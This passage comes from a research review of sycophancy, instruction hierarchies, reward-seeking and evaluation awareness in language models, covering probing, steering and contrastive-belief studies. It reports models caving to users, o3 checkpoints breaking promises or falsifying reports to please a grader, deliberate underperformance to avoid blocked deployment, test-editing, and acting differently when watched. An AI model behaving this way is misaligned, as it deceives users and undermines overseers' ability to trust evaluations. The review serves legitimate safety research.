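The best-known public case involved ratings of this kind. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

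The tests before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to trust the users. People's preference for agreeable answers may therefore have influenced both the model's training and OpenAI's decision to release it.

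The case fits the analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia but doesn't test it, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither account explains what happens inside a model when it agrees, since training rewards the answer regardless of how the model arrives at it.

### The attention heads that respond to doubt

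Genadi and colleagues looked for the place where a user's doubt takes effect in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes on the residual stream (the running activation that each layer adds to), on the MLP blocks and on individual attention heads, and then steered each component away from sycophancy. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer when challenged:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
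|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Steering attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Steering MLP blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Only steering the attention heads clearly beat the random direction in both models. The difference is large in Llama but less certain in Gemma, because the percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, so the drop from 40.7% to 34.4% would be about four answers.

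After the heads were steered, both models kept more correct answers and still corrected wrong ones. The accuracy figures that Genadi and colleagues report imply that Gemma kept a correct answer on 36% of all questions, up from 31%, and corrected a wrong one on 18%, up from 11%. Llama kept far more of its correct answers and corrected about as many wrong ones as before.

To find out what these heads respond to, the researchers compared the 32 heads in Gemma with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. As the model wrote its second answer, the first group attended mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, while the second spread its attention across the whole conversation. But the model has already written the apology, "You are absolutely right", by the time a head attends to it, so the head may be responding to a concession that began elsewhere.

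But a model can apologise without giving in. With the heads steered, Gemma still told the user who doubted its answer about the dinosaurs that they were absolutely correct to question it. It then repeated that the T-Rex and humans lived closer together in time.

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier research. The average cosine between the two was −0.22, and they shared about a third of their most important heads. Steering toward truthfulness made first and second answers more accurate but did not change how often the model gave in. So resisting doubt seems partly separate from getting facts right.

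Pandey found much higher cosines between sycophancy and falsehood than Genadi and colleagues did, but the results don't necessarily conflict because the two studies measured different directions. Pandey's direction separates users who are wrong from users who are right, while Genadi and colleagues' direction separates giving in from holding firm when the user is wrong. A model could use one signal to detect a mistake and another to decide whether to object.

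### How commitment builds up in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, so a correct answer can also become less likely from one sentence to the next. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tried to find the sentences responsible. They gave four models conversations in which the user shared a personal worry or uncertainty, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. They kept only questions that a model got right more than half the time without the earlier conversation or the suggestion.

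For each sentence in the reasoning, they stopped the model just before it and just after it, had it finish 20 times from each point, and compared the results:

importance = accuracy when continuing from before the sentence − accuracy when continuing from after it

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first gives a higher probability to the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Its fifth sentence cites the destroyed village as a reason to lean toward the user's answer. The log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer then drops from +5.4 to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220 to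 1 in favour of the correct answer to 11 to 1 against it.

The researchers trained probes to tell sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. To see when the signal appears, they also trained probes at the end of the prompt and on the 30 tokens leading up to each anchor. A longer version of the paper by Duszenko (2026) compares probes with a classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains, using a looser threshold of 0.2. Guessing would score 50% throughout:

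| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor | End of prompt | At the anchor | Probe, looser threshold | Words only, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 55.1% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 66.7% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 63.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 68.3% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% |

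Duszenko and colleagues conclude that the commitment builds gradually during reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. This is convincing for the Llama model, where the probe performed near chance at the end of the prompt. In the smallest Qwen model, however, most of the signal the probe could detect was already present before the reasoning began. The word-only classifier also did about as well as the probe in both Qwen models and better in Falcon, so only the Llama result is strong evidence of an internal state that the text doesn't reveal.

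The number of anchors is also puzzling. The researchers counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in the Llama model. By their definition, these all come from the 101 conversations in which the model gave in. That is an average of more than 14 per conversation, although the reasoning averaged only about 20 sentences. Accuracy can fall by 50 points at most twice before it reaches zero, so it would have to keep recovering between anchors. Either the model changed course many times in each answer, in which case no single sentence committed it to anything, or the measurements don't quite match the definition.

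About 41% of the anchors gave plausible but false reasons for the user's answer, and another 22% treated the user's suggestion as a constraint to satisfy. Once a model has written a false reason, that reason becomes part of the context for what it writes next, so a slight lean toward the user's answer can grow without further pressure.

### Three accounts of what happens to the correct answer

There are at least three ways in which a model could lose an answer that it normally gives:

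- **The answer never forms.** The user's opinion takes effect before the model has retrieved an answer, and the model retrieves the user's answer instead.
- **The answer is outvoted.** The model retrieves the correct answer, but signals favouring the user's answer outweigh it.
- **The answer is erased.** The model retrieves the correct answer, and something then removes it from the activations.

Intervening at different layers would help show whether the correct answer never forms, forms but is outweighed by the user's influence, or forms and is then erased. If it never forms, removing the user's influence should help only before the layer where the model retrieves an answer. If it is outweighed, removing that influence later should still restore the correct answer. If it is erased, late removal should fail, and a researcher would have to copy the answer in from another run.

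A probe could also help, but only if the researchers trained it on cases where the model gives an answer it wouldn't normally choose, for instance because a user asked for a deliberate mistake. Otherwise the probe may just detect the answer the model is about to give.

### When the user names an answer

The best evidence that the correct answer may never form comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They used questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user's stated opinion favored a wrong option. They patched the last token's activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the model's preference for the correct answer.

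A control experiment swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion. The model then correctly gives a different letter, so patching should have an effect only once the model has retrieved an answer. Patching had an effect from layer 17 in the control, but from about layer 12 when the prompt contained an opinion, so information about the opinion had reached the last token before the answer did.

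Chen and colleagues traced sycophancy to a small group of attention heads. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without a user opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. The heads therefore seem to carry the user's opinion rather than copy an answer letter. Probes on the later heads that retrieve the answer decoded the correct answer when the user gave no opinion, and the user's answer when they gave one.

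*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports a similar redirection. The heads that determine a model's choice copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasion works largely by changing which option they attend to. Both studies fit the earlier finding that Llama did not strongly favour the correct answer at any layer when a user had stated a wrong one. In these cases, the model still has the relevant knowledge and the correct option is still in the prompt, but the model doesn't retrieve it.

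### When the user only expresses doubt

In the dinosaur exchange, the user named no alternative. The model had already written the correct answer in its first reply, so the explanation that the answer never formed can't apply here.

Chen and colleagues found that this kind of doubt works through largely different attention heads. Only four of the ten most important heads were the same as when the user named an answer. Several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer after the user objected, and restoring their output from before the objection made the model favour that answer again. The researchers conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer. For that to happen, the answer must still be available to them, which suggests that it is outweighed rather than erased, at least up to the layers where these heads operate.

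Pandey argues more broadly that models register a user's mistake and agree anyway. In Gemma-2-2B, disabling the heads that respond to false statements raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%, so these heads normally help the model resist agreeing with mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B starts from the same original weights as Llama 3.1 70B but has newer chatbot training, and its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, down from 39%. Most of the shared heads stayed the same, and removing the sycophancy direction raised sycophancy by 27 points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one. The newer training seems to have changed how much influence an existing error signal has.

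This supports outvoting, but less directly than the title of Pandey's paper, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, suggests. Pandey apparently measured the signal whether or not the model gave in, so it might be strong when the model resists and weak when it agrees. Comparing its strength in the two cases would show whether this happens. A model could also have a signal that the user is wrong without having the correct answer, or the reverse.

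### Whether anything is erased

The idea that agreement erases the correct answer has the least support. The main evidence for it is that Joswin and colleagues' probes collapsed after a physician's endorsement, but that could equally mean the probes had been detecting the model's choice. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that a model has to suppress what it knows in order to agree, because sycophantic anchors were easier to tell from neutral sentences than correct anchors were. The difference was 13.5 points in Llama but only 3 to 6 in the other models. Sycophantic anchors also contain the word "user" ten times as often, so wording may explain some of the difference.

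*Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites several studies in which the correct answer survived in intermediate layers. It also reports that an empty challenge can help a model correct its own mistakes if the model may reason at length in its reply. More room to write would give little benefit to a model that had lost the relevant knowledge at the first objection, though it might recover an answer that had disappeared from one layer.

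### What pulls the model toward the user

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight, so their agreement need not come from a wish for approval. They identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small models and set them to zero. This made the models less sycophantic and left their general abilities largely intact, but it also made them less likely to accept claims from experts, reference works and tools, even when those claims would have corrected a mistake.

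The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the weights they found were the same as in the original search, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviours therefore share only some of their weights, so the user could have an additional influence.

Larger models show a similar link between adopting users' answers and accepting corrections. On a mixture of helpful and harmful suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source offered a needed correction, Opus 5 accepted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A developer who simply weakened the pull toward users' claims might therefore get a model that keeps its wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

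## Whose preference a model follows when user, developer and grader disagree

A chatbot's answer could reflect the wishes of the user, the company that trained the model, the developer who built a product on it, or the grader that scored it in training, and the user may want something different from the other three. If a model has anything like accountability, it matters which of these parties it is accountable to.

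### The order that developers intend

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names three "principals" that Claude should serve: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. *Understanding Principals*, a chapter of the constitution, gives Anthropic the highest authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a similar order, with fixed rules above defaults that developers or users can change. As *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the policy, a model should by default ignore instructions in untrusted data, such as a web page it has opened.

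These instructions reach a model through different parts of its prompt. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) rank the system prompt first, then the user's message, the earlier conversation, and tool outputs. A model also has to work out what counts as an instruction. Suppose a tool returns an email asking when a company will release its next product. The question is only information if the user wants a summary of new emails, but it becomes a request if the user wants the model to answer them. That request may conflict with a system prompt that forbids discussing projects with outsiders.

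Graders are not part of this order. Developers use them to measure how well a model serves the other parties, and don't intend the model to try to please graders.

### How models handle conflicting instructions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models 41 kinds of conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON (a data format) and a user asking for plain prose. When only one instruction was present, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the two conflicted, the models followed the system prompt from 10% to 96% of the time.

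A model might favour the system prompt only because it comes first. The researchers therefore also put both instructions into one user message, and calculated

system authority = rate of following the system prompt − rate of following the first instruction in a single user message

A positive score means that an instruction has more influence when it comes from the system prompt. Gemma-4-31B scored +0.45 and GPT-OSS-20B scored +0.20, but Llama-3.1-8B, which many of the sycophancy experiments use, scored −0.29. Moving an instruction to the system prompt therefore weakens it in Llama, the reverse of what developers intend. Size may matter, since the two smaller Gemma 4 models scored −0.03 and +0.19.

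Llama's activations still contain information about which side will win. The best probe predicted the winner with 97% accuracy from activations just before the model began its answer. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which option was in the system prompt reached 80%. But this classifier added up the separate effects of these features, so it couldn't represent a rule such as "Llama tends to write prose rather than JSON, whoever asks for it". Some of the probe's 17-point advantage may therefore come from the model's tendency to favor certain formats.

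The steering results raise the same doubt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions. Adding the average at layer 12 made Llama follow the system prompt in 53.0% of its coherent answers, up from 13.2%. In two of the conflicts, this worked whichever option the system prompt asked for. In the other two, JSON against plain text and past against present tense, it worked for only one option, which would be expected if the vector partly pushed the model towards a particular format. As in other cases, the direction that best separated the two outcomes steered poorly, reaching only 15.6%.

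### Rank in the prompt and rank in the world

At least one model seems to represent the right to give instructions separately from expertise or social position. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B one instruction in the system prompt and an incompatible one from the user. It also put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, or one to the journal *Nature* and the other to a personal blog, or one to a majority and the other to a minority.

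Zeng trained probes to predict which instruction Llama would follow. The probe direction for conflicts between system and user was nearly orthogonal to the directions for the three social conflicts, which resembled one another. This suggests that Llama represents directive authority and standing separately. However, the social conflicts all put both instructions in one message, which could explain part of the resemblance.

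Zeng then calculated how much the text of each instruction contributed to the first token of the answer. The system prompt contributed at least as much as the user's instruction in only 6.5% of cases. When Zeng attributed one instruction to a majority and the other to a minority, the majority's contributed at least as much in 71.0% of cases. So a model that largely disregards the ranking of system prompt over user can still respond to a claim about what most people do.

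Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, made this calculation for each attention head. In heads where the user's text contributed more than the system prompt, they strengthened the system prompt's contribution and weakened the user's. In one test, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B followed the system prompt from 4.9% to 92.0%. Adding an instruction to always follow the system prompt's constraint raised it only to 31.7%.

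The success of the researchers' method shows that the system prompt's instruction is still available and that the user's instruction normally outweighs it, much as a user's doubt can outweigh a correct answer. It doesn't show that the model itself ranks the two parties, because the method requires the researchers to specify in advance which text should win.

### Where the order is lost

A model can't apply an order of priority unless it distinguishes the sources of its text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes probes that use a token's activations to estimate whether the text came from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself.

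Models can also fail at later steps. Kariyappa and Suh examined the written reasoning of three models and sorted the models' failures into three kinds: overlooking the higher-ranking instruction, noticing it but ranking it wrongly, and ranking it correctly but writing an answer that breaks it. When the researchers inserted unrelated exchanges between two conflicting instructions about the form of an answer, Qwen3.6-35B's failures shifted from wrong ranking to overlooking the system prompt. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly ranked the instructions correctly but didn't act on the ranking.

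In another test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. With one unrelated exchange in between, Gemma obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time. With eight, it never did, though it could still identify the conflict almost perfectly when asked to look for one. A model can therefore fail to follow the order of priority even when it is able to work it out.

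### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

None of these experiments involves a grader, whose influence is harder to study because it usually agrees with the developer. If a grader rewards working code, a model that follows the grader's preferences and one that follows its developers' intentions will both write working code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

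The researchers could have stated a grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. They trained the belief into the model instead, in four steps:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style of code and a rival authority prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals.
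3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

The rival was users in general, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, or a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop for building a list in the programming language Python. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

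The test needs two authorities with conflicting preferences to show which one a model follows. An earlier version used only one authority and tested models trained to please a known party. The results were about the same whichever party the documents described. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

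### The grader gap

For a style f, a grader G and a rival D, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate of f (G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

Suppose f is the comprehension. The first copy believes that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops, and writes comprehensions 70% of the time. The second copy believes the reverse and writes them 30% of the time. The grader gap is the difference, 40 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences equally strongly would score −40.

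Percentage-point differences can hide large effects when a style is already very common or very rare. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on this research, therefore also uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the example, the log-odds gap is 0.85 − (−0.85) ≈ 1.7. Rates of 99% and 95% differ by only 4 percentage points, but their log-odds gap is almost the same, 4.60 − 2.94 ≈ 1.7.

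A simple model shows what the gap captures. Suppose that the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by g, the rival's shifts them by d, and without either they would be b. The first copy then has log-odds of b + g − d and the second b − g + d, so the gap is

(b + g − d) − (b − g + d) = 2(g − d)

The gap measures how much more influence the grader has than its rival, not how much either has. A score of zero could mean that the model ignores both or responds equally strongly to both.

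### How the grader's influence grew during training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning that aimed to make the model more capable, before any safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

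Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap changed comparatively little in the three pairs without a grader. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but weaker and less consistent on two other sets the researchers examined closely.

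The flat results for pairs without a grader don't quite rule out a simpler explanation for the increase, that later checkpoints just absorbed the documents better. If a later checkpoint responded twice as strongly to every party, 2(g − d) would double, so a grader gap that was already positive would grow while a gap near zero would stay near zero. The researchers examined this possibility separately, along with others such as longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the increase. Still, all the evidence of growth comes from one training run.

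### Honesty that depends on the grader

A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the procedure with honesty. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, they swapped the two. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it could finish its programming task only by using it. It broke the promise at these rates:

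| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader gap grew from 16 points to 78. The gap was also small early and large late in a second test, in which the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

Documents that led the late checkpoint to believe the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed how often it broke its promise. But it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. This is worrying for developers, because a model like this could pass an honesty test and then behave differently once it believed something else would score well.

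### Checks on models with known preferences

To check that the method didn't always point to the grader, the researchers tested it on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. In the version trained to please the grader, for example, the gap between grader and users was 81 points.

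On three other sets of tasks, the method still identified the versions that pleased the grader and the leadership, but the version meant to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers note that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its new preference least well. Its gaps had still moved toward users compared with the original model's. The method is therefore probably more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for identifying which party a single model prefers.

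The researchers also tested two models they had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 for passing programming tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. During this training, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Redwood had independently judged that GPT-OSS-120B learned to pursue rewards faster than Kimi did. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

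Several weaknesses remain. The documents about one party may be more believable than those about another, though this can't explain changes between checkpoints that received the same documents. The training may also have changed the models in unintended ways. A model that shows no gap may have failed to recall the documents during the task. Because the method relies entirely on behaviour, it gives good evidence that a belief about the grader affects what a model does, but it doesn't locate that belief in the activations.

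### What models write about their judges

Models sometimes mention their judges explicitly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3's written reasoning during the same stretch of training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario.

In one task, for example, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code, and whether they would detect its workaround for a requirement. In another, it had to copy its private survey answers for a safety board. It reasoned that the board couldn't check the copy, then considered the risk that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the copy with the original.

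Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of alignment and in difficult engineering tasks. In the task about falsifying reports, the rate rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't simply due to the model writing more. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" also came to refer more often to something outside the task.

In one test, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its deployment. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training, but not when scoring below the threshold would stop deployment. This suggests that the model reasoned about its judges mainly when it could gain from underperforming.

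Later alignment training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the task about falsifying reports fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible programming task, metagaming hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score would stop deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance or other misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that where metagaming disappeared from the text, the model may have stopped reasoning about its judges, or it may have kept doing so without writing it down.

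Metagaming and reward-seeking don't always go together. A model can think about its grader and decide to ignore it, or follow its grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that, in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use, where Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

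Newer models can also work to find out how they will be scored on a task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

### Objections to the reward-seeking account

One objection is that models may have learned about graders from ordinary text. A request to solve a problem accurately resembles schoolwork, and students often try to guess what their teachers will reward. A model might therefore associate such tasks with grading, and reinforcement learning might strengthen the association whenever it helped. This is a plausible origin for the concept, but ordinary text alone can't explain why the grader's influence grew between o3 checkpoints, because they had all learned from the same text.

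Critics also argue that a model that follows a grader may be interpreting the task reasonably. A model sees only text and has to infer who wrote it and why. In the odd-number problem, it might conclude that the real task is to notice the line of code that rewards even numbers. These critics think the distinction between a task's story and what lies outside it exists mainly in the researcher's mind. Researchers who study metagaming accept that the term's definition needs work, but reply that some cases are clear, such as a model that considers whether a monitor will catch it cheating when nobody has mentioned a monitor.

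The contrastive experiments partly answer this objection, because their prompts contain no scoring rule and the documents make clear that users or the leadership want the opposite. But a short programming exercise with no real user still looks like something a grader will score. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint reasoned that it was probably in a training environment and chose its quotation marks on that basis. The objection would be weaker if the gap were just as large on work that clearly came from a customer.

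The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so their results don't show whether a finished product would put developers' wishes first. The 33-point gap in GPT-OSS-120B is evidence that it would not, since OpenAI had released that model to the public and Redwood had not yet modified it.

Another objection is that, although models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants, this does not explain most of their everyday faults. Training may also leave models with habits that once earned reward and persist even when they serve no purpose. For example, a coding assistant may keep overstating its success after a user has made clear that they dislike this, whereas an assistant trying to satisfy its judge should stop. Other researchers disagree, because they see models exploit loopholes in everyday programming as well. Both may be right about different situations, and the contrastive studies'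 claims about reward-seeking cover only the kinds of task tested.

Sycophancy could be a habit of this sort. Højmark and colleagues didn't test it, and the "users" in their documents are a worldwide community of programmers rather than one person who has just questioned an answer. To test it directly, researchers could adapt the contrastive documents to teach one copy of a model that graders reward standing by a correct answer while users prefer agreement, and teach another copy the reverse. Both copies would then be given the exchange about the dinosaurs. If the first copy gave in much less often, beliefs about a grader would be part of the cause. If both gave in equally often, habit would become a more likely explanation, provided that the copies could recall the documents and that users' supposed preferences weren't cancelling out the grader's.

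## Whether expecting to be watched or held responsible changes what a model does

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed their judges wanted. A model might also behave differently just because it expects to be judged, as people do when they have to justify an opinion to a stranger. Most research on this concerns evaluation awareness, meaning internal or written signs that a model thinks it is being tested.

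A model that takes its situation to be a test could believe any of the following:

- The scene is artificial, so the customers or patients in it don't exist.
- Someone is watching, so a person or program will examine what the model does.
- What the observer sees will have consequences, for instance for whether a company releases the model.

A model can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A model writing dialogue for a play has no reason to expect anyone to judge it, while a company may well review its chatbot's conversations with real customers. Accountability in Bovens's sense involves an observer and possible consequences, but the situation doesn't have to be artificial. Believing that a scene is artificial might have the opposite effect from believing that someone is watching, since a model could reason that it can't harm people who don't exist.

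### Test prompts in six open models

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, from August 2026, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers built a probe from the difference in average activations between prompts that suggested a real user and matched prompts that suggested an evaluator. They then tested whether it could distinguish different material: real ChatGPT conversations and items from MASK, an honesty test. At the best layer, the probe separated the conversations from the test items with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. A control with random directions suggested that this separation wasn't a general property of the activations.

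At several other layers, especially in the two Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the probe scored the honesty test as more like ordinary use than the real conversations were. This suggests that the direction also responds to something other than testing. The conversations and the test items differ in topic, style and length, and Devbunova's results with exam formats show that such differences can easily distort a probe's scores.

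The researchers had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies to 1,000 MASK prompts for signs of test awareness, from 0 (no sign) to 3 (strategic adaptation). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's score and GPT-5.4's score was below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

That number makes the link look weaker than it may be, because hardly any replies mentioned a test. If a share p of replies show some awareness and each reply counts separately, the correlation can't be much higher than

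√(3p(1 − p))

even for a perfect probe. This is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of replies showed some sign, and only 0.07 for Nemotron, where 0.17% did. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the best correlation for a random direction was higher than the best one for the probe. The internal signal therefore seems to be a poor guide to when a model will write about being tested.

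The researchers also steered four of the models toward the evaluation side of the direction. The average score for written awareness rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and at some settings the model returned nothing. The researchers used MASK's prompts but not its honesty scores, so they didn't measure whether steering made the models more honest. Their result shows that the direction can make a model talk about tests, but doesn't show whether it changes how the model answers them.

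The Olmo models come with saved versions from several stages of training. The version that had only learned to predict text already separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Training on examples of good answers made the separation clearer, and later stages hardly changed the direction that separates them. A model can therefore learn what tests look like before anyone rewards it for doing well on them.

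### How often Claude appears to recognise a test

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English, can be used to compare tests with real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They counted the model as aware of being tested in a transcript if the autoencoder's explanation for any of 50 random tokens referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on ten evaluations, and on seven of those it never mentioned a test in its text.

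The table also includes rates from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, and the audits are simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct.

| Model | Situation | Signs of test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Opus 4.6 | Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% of the time |
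| Opus 4.6 | Internal use of Claude Code | 2 of 50 transcripts |
| Opus 4.6 | Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% of transcripts |
| Mythos Preview | Simulated audits | 7.6% of turns |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use of Claude Code | about 0.3% of turns |

Both Opus transcripts from Claude Code were about designing evaluations, so even those may not be mistakes by the tool. The two models' rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted turns for one and mostly whole transcripts for the other.

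Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measurement in two further ways. Steering toward evaluation awareness raised the rate and steering away lowered it on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate never rose after a rewrite and often fell, although some differences were within the noise.

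This is reasonable evidence that the rates rise and fall with something like suspicion of a test, but they shouldn't be taken literally. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, it wrote about its suspicions more often than the autoencoder detected them. Even tokens right next to the written suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it.

It is also unclear which belief the rates measure. The explanations for SWE-bench sometimes named the benchmark, so the model may just have recognised a well-known set of problems. In one audit, Mythos Preview refused to help a user buy highly enriched uranium on a darknet market. Anthropic interprets the explanations as showing that the model saw the scenario as either a role-play exercise or a safety evaluation, and only the evaluation would involve a judge.

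### What happens when researchers turn the signal down

Anthropic came closer to separating observation from testing when it steered an early version of Mythos Preview during audits. It built three vectors from paired prompts. The vectors represented an agent recognising a test, monitored outputs, and an agent behaving differently when observed. Anthropic then steered against each vector at a strength that rarely disturbed the output.

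Steering moderately increased misconduct. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model rose most, with smaller increases in obeying harmful system prompts and deceiving users. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Control vectors unrelated to testing had weaker effects.

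So expecting a test or an observer probably made this model a little more careful. But writing about testing and monitoring AI systems is usually about harm, so the vectors may also contain a general alertness to danger. Anthropic could check this by asking the steered model to rate how harmful the requests are. If its ratings stayed the same while it cooperated more, no longer expecting an observer would explain the change better than being less alert to danger. The three vectors may also overlap, since steering against any of them made the model mention tests less often.

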